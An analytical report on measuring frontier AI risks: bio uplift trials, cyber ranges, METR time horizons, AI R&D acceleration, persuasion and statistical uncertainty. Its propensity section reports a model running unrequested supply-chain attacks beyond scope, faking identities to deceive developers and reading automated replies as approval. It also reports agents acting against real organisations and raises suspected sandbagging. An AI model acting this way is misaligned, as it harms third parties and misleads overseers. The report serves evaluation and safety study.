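The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, but the internet group's rate was only 6.6%. Starting from that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17.5%. By a standard approximation, detecting a doubling to 13.2% with 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group.

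The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive and very little chance that access at least triples the likelihood of success. The researchers did this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test specified beforehand.

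Participants with language models also got further in tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the group without models got that far. This suggests that the models helped people to get started, although the steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones. With more than eight weeks, some of those people might have finished.

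The trial also made some parts of the work easier than they would be for an attacker. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one process. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a novice could set up a laboratory and work alone.

### Hand skill or bad advice

One explanation for the low success rates is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and can't easily get from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Some findings from the trial support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to do things. People who used the models more weren't more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet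 group became more confident that the models would have helped.

The researchers had expected the cell-growing task to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement, which people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a language model.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Before assembling DNA in the laboratory, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of the group succeeded.

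This makes the manual work look easier. If 56 people had a workable plan, 21% of them succeeded, but if only 29 did, 41% succeeded. The higher figure may be too optimistic for the rest of the group, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the models' bad advice was clearly part of the problem. Poor manual skill probably was too, since 17 people failed with a plan that could have worked.

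The distinction matters because newer models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can teach someone to handle cells. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and cope better with poorly written prompts. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, but this is a prediction from transcripts, since no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published yet.

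Automation could also reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. The project reduced the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People chose the problem and set the limits. They also improved the starting materials when GPT-5 got internet access and analysis tools, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the model. The result is evidence about a well-equipped company rather than a lone novice, who would have no such laboratory.

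### How developers reach a judgement

Developers have to decide about new models without a current laboratory trial. In November 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, met its High threshold for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that results on the biological tests for the High level fell slightly, while those for the Critical level improved a little overall. The blogger doubts that the models belong at Critical, but isn't confident and worries that they may have underperformed on purpose.

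Both OpenAI's committee and the third parties that Anthropic wants to judge its safety arguments have to rely on expert opinion here. Experts have already shaped the evidence by writing the questions and deciding what counts as a good plan, and someone must then estimate how far on-screen results would carry over to a laboratory. The 2025 trial is the best public evidence of this, but its interval includes both no effect and a doubling, and the models it tested are more than a year old.

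Assessments at the higher thresholds probably depend even more on opinion. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 mainly concern experts developing new weapons, and a trial with novices doesn't measure how much a model would help an expert. Researchers could give experts proxy tasks, but other experts would have to judge whether these tasks were hard in the same way as developing a new weapon.

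A larger trial with a current model would give developers firmer evidence about novices. If success were as rare as in the 2025 trial, the new trial would need more than 600 participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks in 2025. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months, so the company would probably have replaced the tested model by the time the results were available.

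## Cyber risk

Testers can assess cyber risk more realistically than biological risk, because they can let a model attack computers set up for the purpose and see whether it gets in. They find it harder to judge how closely these practice targets resemble a defended network. By 2026 the best models were solving some tests almost every time, so those tests could no longer measure progress.

### Single challenges

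In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a string of text, called the flag, where a model can reach it only by breaking into the target. A program checks the string, so scoring doesn't require expert judgement. AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert.

No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on single attempts in AISI's expert-level tests. With five attempts at each challenge, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 points) of them at least once, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% (±19.8 points).

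Those percentages and margins match a set of 21 challenges, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead is therefore a difference of four challenges. The gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 on single attempts is about six points, well inside the margin of error.

GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the easier levels, so those levels can't measure improvement in later models. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag set for the same reason (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

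### Simulated networks

A single challenge tests one skill, but an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out the whole sequence. Its 32-step range, The Last Ones, runs from a first survey of a company network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

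Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer checkpoint of Mythos completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs.

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at this range. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed it, which makes a real improvement more likely. The earlier checkpoint's failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part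 of the network.

Published counts for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differ:

| Source | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card, 23 April 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| AISI, as Axios reported about a week later | 2 of 10 |
| AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The count of two comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's May post attributes the rise for Mythos to the newer checkpoint but doesn't explain the rise for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had supplied two checkpoints, one close to the launch version and one that refused less often, so the counts may come from different versions. AISI may also have repeated the test or re-marked some runs. Neither organisation has confirmed any of these possibilities.

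Chance could explain the difference if these were separate batches of runs. A model with a 20% chance of finishing each run will finish one, two or three runs in 77% of ten-run batches. Any of these counts supports the conclusion that GPT-5.5 can sometimes complete the attack. They are much weaker evidence for a ranking, since the counts Axios compares, two for GPT-5.5 and three for Mythos, differ by only one run.

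OpenAI tests its models on its own cyber ranges, which have 15 scenarios, and counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 passed 14, GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. The pass rule is generous, because a model that succeeds in only one attempt in ten would still pass a scenario 81% of the time. A pass can therefore show that a model is able to complete a scenario, but not that it does so reliably enough for an attacker to depend on it.

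### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also uses its single challenges to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, estimated from its success rates. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which AISI measured for over a third of the tasks and took from experts' estimates for the others. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates the newest models' abilities but keeps results comparable over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

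To find the trend, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/d)

Here d is the doubling time. AISI estimated it at 8 months in November 2025. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate.

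The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. A Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The three estimates are fairly close, but all use human working time to measure difficulty, so they could share an error. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

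If AISI overestimated the time humans need for every task by the same proportion, each time horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would still be right. Overestimating only the long tasks would make the newest models seem to have improved faster than they did. This second possibility is more worrying because only six tasks take an estimated eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

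Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI couldn't determine the task length at which the models would start to fail, or how far they exceeded the trends. It left open whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

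The pace also affects how long defenders have before similar abilities reach models that anyone can download. In July AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the July gap is roughly one to one and a half doublings. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no cyber capability results from after October.

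### What the simulations leave out

AISI's ranges have no staff watching for intruders, little of the software that companies use to detect and block them, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. These omissions inflate the success rate, because one alarm could end an attack on a defended network. If each of the 32 steps carried a 2% risk of detection, and detection always stopped the attack, the chance of getting through unnoticed would be 0.98³², or about 52%. A model that finished 6 of 10 runs without that risk would then be expected to finish about 3. At a 5% risk per step, it would be expected to finish about 1.

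The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI built the range to include a route to full control, which a well-kept network may not have. Both make the simulated attack easier than a complete real one. But the range's weaknesses are common ones, such as unpatched software, bad settings and reused passwords, so a neglected small company could look a lot like it. AISI concludes that Mythos can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has gained access.

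Other features of the test make the models look weaker than they might be in an attacker's hands. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and no human expert steered it away from dead ends. The range also has only one target, but some criminals don't care which company they break into. If an attack works on 30% of similar networks, a criminal who tries ten has a 97% chance of at least one success, assuming the outcomes are independent.

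When a cyber range has no penalty for setting off alarms, a model may set off some that it could have avoided if told to. Its noisy behaviour there is therefore poor evidence of how stealthy it can be.

Direct tests of evasion suggest that defences still matter. Irregular tests models separately on attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and avoiding detection. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in every attempt at the network challenges but in only 52% of attempts at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 scored 54% in April, though the challenges may have changed since then. These figures show no improvement across the three models in evasion, which AISI's ranges don't require.

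Models can sometimes get past defences. One of OpenAI's own cyber ranges temporarily locks the agent out if it triggers too many defensive measures. GPT-5.5 got through this range at least once in 16 trials, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never did. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

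### Checks on real systems

The British government's defensive work offers a limited check on the simulations. According to an AISI case study, its engineers used frontier models in July 2026 to search the institute's research platform for misconfigurations. AISI's simulated ranges contain the same kind of weakness, but the platform was a working system. The government's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on finding vulnerabilities with AI models, and AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in this work.

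This supports the view that the models' ability to find flaws carries over to real software, but it doesn't confirm that they could carry out a long attack on a real company. Defenders have permission to inspect their systems, lose little when a lead proves false and don't have to hide. They can also stop once they have found the weakness, whereas an attacker still has to exploit it and move further into the network.

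Irregular's FrontierCyber suite comes closer to an attacker's task. It contains 226 challenges on current, commercially available software and hardware, and nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
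| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol's results barely changed between easy and hard. Irregular's difficulty predictions are therefore a poor guide to how well these models perform, except at the highest difficulty level. AISI's levels, which depend on human experience, could have the same problem.

Several of Astra's successes used zero-days, flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. One was in the latest version of a widely used database system and would let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer that users normally have, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

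### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

OpenAI has described its High level as covering models that can either develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The Critical level differs mainly in requiring the model to work without human guidance and, for zero-days, to break into many hardened systems.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 fell short of this. OpenAI had it search widely used, hardened software for flaws over several days. It found credible leads but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI said its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work, and classed its cyber capability as High.

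On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. The company designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and published most of the supporting results two days later.

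The system card shows many of its scores only as charts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary source, gives figures for most of them:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known browser-engine flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same for 20 newer flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
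| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 targets, nearly all through zero-days | 4.5% | 45.5% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative of these results. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw from its training and used it. Astra scored 39% on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the scoring seems to differ. ExploitBench combines five attempts and gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full success.

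SRE-Bench and Sandbox Bench are better evidence of skill, since they use private programs and mostly unknown flaws that Astra could hardly have memorised. But Sandbox Bench has only 22 targets, and OpenAI built it around software like that in its internal systems. The automated tests clearly show that Astra is more capable than its predecessor, but not whether it meets the definition of Critical, which concerns hardened systems in real use.

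OpenAI addressed that question with expert-led tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence that Astra can work independently than ordinary security research with AI, in which a person usually chooses where to look. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies of itself working in parallel.

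After 29 hours, Astra had a working browser attack that escaped the sandbox. The experts later found that the tested browser lacked some of the protections in the released version, so this attack doesn't establish that Astra could break into an ordinary user's browser. OpenAI therefore asked Astra to adapt it. OpenAI also reports that Astra combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

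OpenAI's conclusion appears to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets. The two may have given the model different amounts of time and computation, and neither defines "hardened" precisely enough to compare the targets. The evidence is strong enough to justify treating Astra as Critical as a precaution, including the limits OpenAI placed on its release. It is weaker support for the literal claim that Astra can break into many well-protected systems on its own, partly because the published expert-led tests cover only one browser and one operating system.

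## Autonomous action, AI research and persuasion

In biology and cyber security, testers mostly want to know what a person could do with a model's help. Testers also worry about harm that doesn't require such a person. A model could pursue a harmful course for many hours without direction, speed up AI development so much that safety work can't keep up, or shift people's beliefs in ordinary conversation. None of these risks has a test as clear as the cyber security exercises in which a model must find a hidden flag.

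### METR's time horizon

METR measures autonomy with a time horizon like the one AISI uses for hacking, but usually at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, even if it finishes them in minutes.

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. Each model then tried every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results. One way to write the curve is

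chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds as going from eight to 16. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 64-hour tasks. Someone who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon, which in this example is only a quarter as long.

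In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the suite has few very long tasks and METR more often had to guess how long people would take on them.

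Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the method can measure. METR estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, with a reported interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. If five 16-hour tasks alone determined where the curve crosses 50%, with b again at 1, a model that solved two of them would have a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that solved three would have a horizon of 24 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The result is good evidence that Mythos can complete most of the suite's tasks, but not of how far its abilities extend beyond them.

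METR responded in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month doubling time. These figures come from one news outlet citing another, so they are less reliable than METR's published intervals.

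Changing the test suite can also change the measured trend. When METR replaced its first suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems measured on both versions and found that a gap of one doubling on the old suite became about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, a seven-month doubling time would shrink to just under six months with no change in the models. Seven systems are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change of suite.

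### What a long task leaves out

A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for two working days. METR's original tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks are so unlike real work that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, and that the people who set the human times were a small and biased sample. The objection to the human times seems too strong, since a consistent error in them would shift every model's horizon without changing the trend. The criticism of the tasks is harder to answer. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals at work often change along the way and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

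The threat model for autonomous action also includes steps that ordinary software tasks don't cover, such as a model copying itself to other computers. AISI built a separate benchmark, RepliBench, to look for signs of that ability. A long time horizon makes such behaviour more feasible but doesn't indicate whether a model would attempt it.

### Tests of AI research

Outside testers can give an agent an AI research task and compare its result with a person's. According to METR, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic counts the model as passing if it beats the score a person reached in a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. This gives a clear answer only for problems where somebody has already decided what to improve and how to score it.

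METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first use, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated from interviews that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run.

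GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains from two older models were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best agent was more cost-effective than people only for small improvements. But the cost of human work is very uncertain, and the agents started from a program that people had already improved at least 77 times, so few easy gains remained. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra.

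A model's ability to choose what to study is harder to test. As part of the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got a similar result from complete projects. They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges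 of rival answers to their own questions. Together with METR's result, these cases suggest that the models of mid-2026 were much better at carrying out research than at judging it.

### What developers measure inside

Models can speed up research without doing it alone, so developers also measure how much models contribute to their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would directly affect the index. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not the company's rate of progress, which could change little if the tasks Claude leads weren't the ones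 slowing researchers down.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on speed, and one way to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress. The company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied internal data on training, computation and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

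METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The rate on Anthropic's index of benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

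In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity isn't the company's. The two figures can both be roughly right. If half of the time needed to develop a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for experiments that AI doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only 1.85 times as fast.

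Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the baseline. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, just short of double. But Anthropic's baseline is progress without significant AI help, and researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, so the multiple would be larger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra, who read METR's report and Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's range includes values on both sides of it. The METR team also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it consists of easily checked tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

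Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access and tokens.

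METR explains that its estimate is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic published in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models. An assessment limited to public releases would have found less acceleration.

### How often a model oversteps

In September 2026 AISI published a propensity evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. It put the model in a simulated security test and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. Nobody had asked for such attacks, and the targets were outside the task's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and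 used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the first two percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With those counts, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance alone, though Astra's true rate in this scenario could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%.

Even a precise rate would describe only the scenario. A rate over several scenarios is an average:

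overall rate = sum of (share of runs in each scenario × rate in that scenario)

Suppose a model oversteps in 50% of runs when it meets an obstacle with an unguarded way round it, and in 1% of other runs. If testers use the two situations equally often, they will report an overall rate of 25.5%. If the obstacle appears in one run in a hundred, they will report about 1.5% for the same model. AISI based its scenario on earlier incidents, as a tester should when looking for a known kind of failure. The 29.2% therefore can't be used to predict how often Astra will attack somebody in ordinary use.

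The choice of scenario can reverse how two models rank. In OpenAI's tests with security systems left as bait, Sol often went after them and Astra never did. OpenAI also states that its alignment evaluations overall show Astra to be less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both sets of results can be correct. Astra may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning a general rule about staying in scope. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

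Smaller details of the set-up also matter. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reply of "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so ambiguous wording can't be the whole explanation.

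AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the result measures the model rather than the product. The institute says the main limitation is that Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. However, similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. In an earlier AISI cyber evaluation with access to the live internet, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

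### Trials of persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion directly. As in an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to talk to a model or join a comparison group, and they ask everyone for their views before and after. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average changes of view.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. These gains were larger than those from using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual. Testing a model with its ordinary settings can therefore understate how persuasive a political campaign could make it. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make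 their claims less accurate.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at AISI and Oxford, compared AI systems with two groups of expert persuaders. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The donation result is more important for a safety tester because people can report a changed opinion to please a researcher, but giving away money costs them something. Experts are also a demanding baseline, since beating an ordinary volunteer would show only that a model writes fluently. However, the ratio alone doesn't show how large the effect is. If a canvasser raised an average of £1 more than no conversation, the AI would raise almost £3 more, and if the canvasser raised 10p more, the AI would raise almost 30p more.

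Persuasion trials show that models can persuade people, but not how much harm a hostile group could do. Participants have agreed to take part in a conversation that a voter could quit. On the other hand, a campaign can run a model in thousands of conversations at once for far less than it would pay canvassers. Researchers also can't ethically try to talk people into fraud or violence, so they use charity and policy questions instead, and people may resist more when a request is plainly against their interests.

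### How mature the measurements are

Persuasion trials have the soundest design of the measurements in these three domains because they observe real people, use random assignment and can include expert baselines. But developers have done the least to connect their results to decisions. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, so even a large effect wouldn't cross any of its thresholds, though it could count toward one of Google DeepMind's.

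METR's time horizon is better established for tracking models over time, with a published method and explicit intervals, but it depends heavily on one organisation. Costa examined 71 quantitative results on AI progress and traced 52 of them to METR's programme. Because those results share tasks and scoring choices, they can share errors, and no other long-running series covers enough of the same models to reveal them. Propensity rates are less developed, since testers haven't agreed on a set of scenarios and two careful teams can rank the same models in opposite orders.

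Measurements of models' ability to do AI research are least mature where the stakes for the developer are highest. Outsiders can repeat the NanoGPT test, but it covers one narrow problem. The evidence that bears directly on Anthropic's threshold comes from inside the company, so a second evaluator would need Anthropic's permission to check it.

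## How certain a score is

A test score is an estimate, and chance affects it in two ways. A different set of questions would have been slightly easier or harder for the model, and many models answer differently when testers repeat a question. Testers need to know the size of both effects before they compare a score with a capability threshold or another model's score.

### From a score to an interval

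Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the model's true success rate is probably between 53% and 67%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

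A comparison of two models includes the uncertainty of both scores. If one model gets 60% and another gets 66% on separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, so the second model's lead could easily be luck. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by giving both models the same questions and looking at those where only one model was right. If the second model alone was right on 16 questions and the first alone on 4, the lead is still six points but its standard error is only 2.2 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

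The formula is unreliable for small counts. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, p and the standard error are both zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to succeed. A better approach is to work out which true success rates could plausibly produce ten failures. A model with a success rate of r fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − r)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when r is 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out only rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

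AISI's first result for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones was three completed runs in ten. The simple formula gives an interval from 2% to 58% for this result. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 11% to 60%, so the result is compatible with any true rate in that range. The Wilson interval contains every rate for which three successes would be within 1.96 standard errors of the expected result, with the standard error calculated from that rate instead of the observed score.

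This uncertainty makes fixed thresholds awkward. In *HiBayES*, a paper from AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ask whether, with a threshold of 25% correct, a score of 24.9% is harmless while 25.1% is risky. They prefer to base decisions on the probability that a model's true rate is above the threshold. If a tester starts by treating every true rate as equally likely, a model that gets 24 of 100 questions right has a 44% chance of a true rate above 25%, and one that gets 26 right has a 62% chance. A developer could promise to add protections whenever that chance exceeds 10%, which on this test would mean adding them for any model that gets 20 or more questions right.

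### These questions or all questions of the kind

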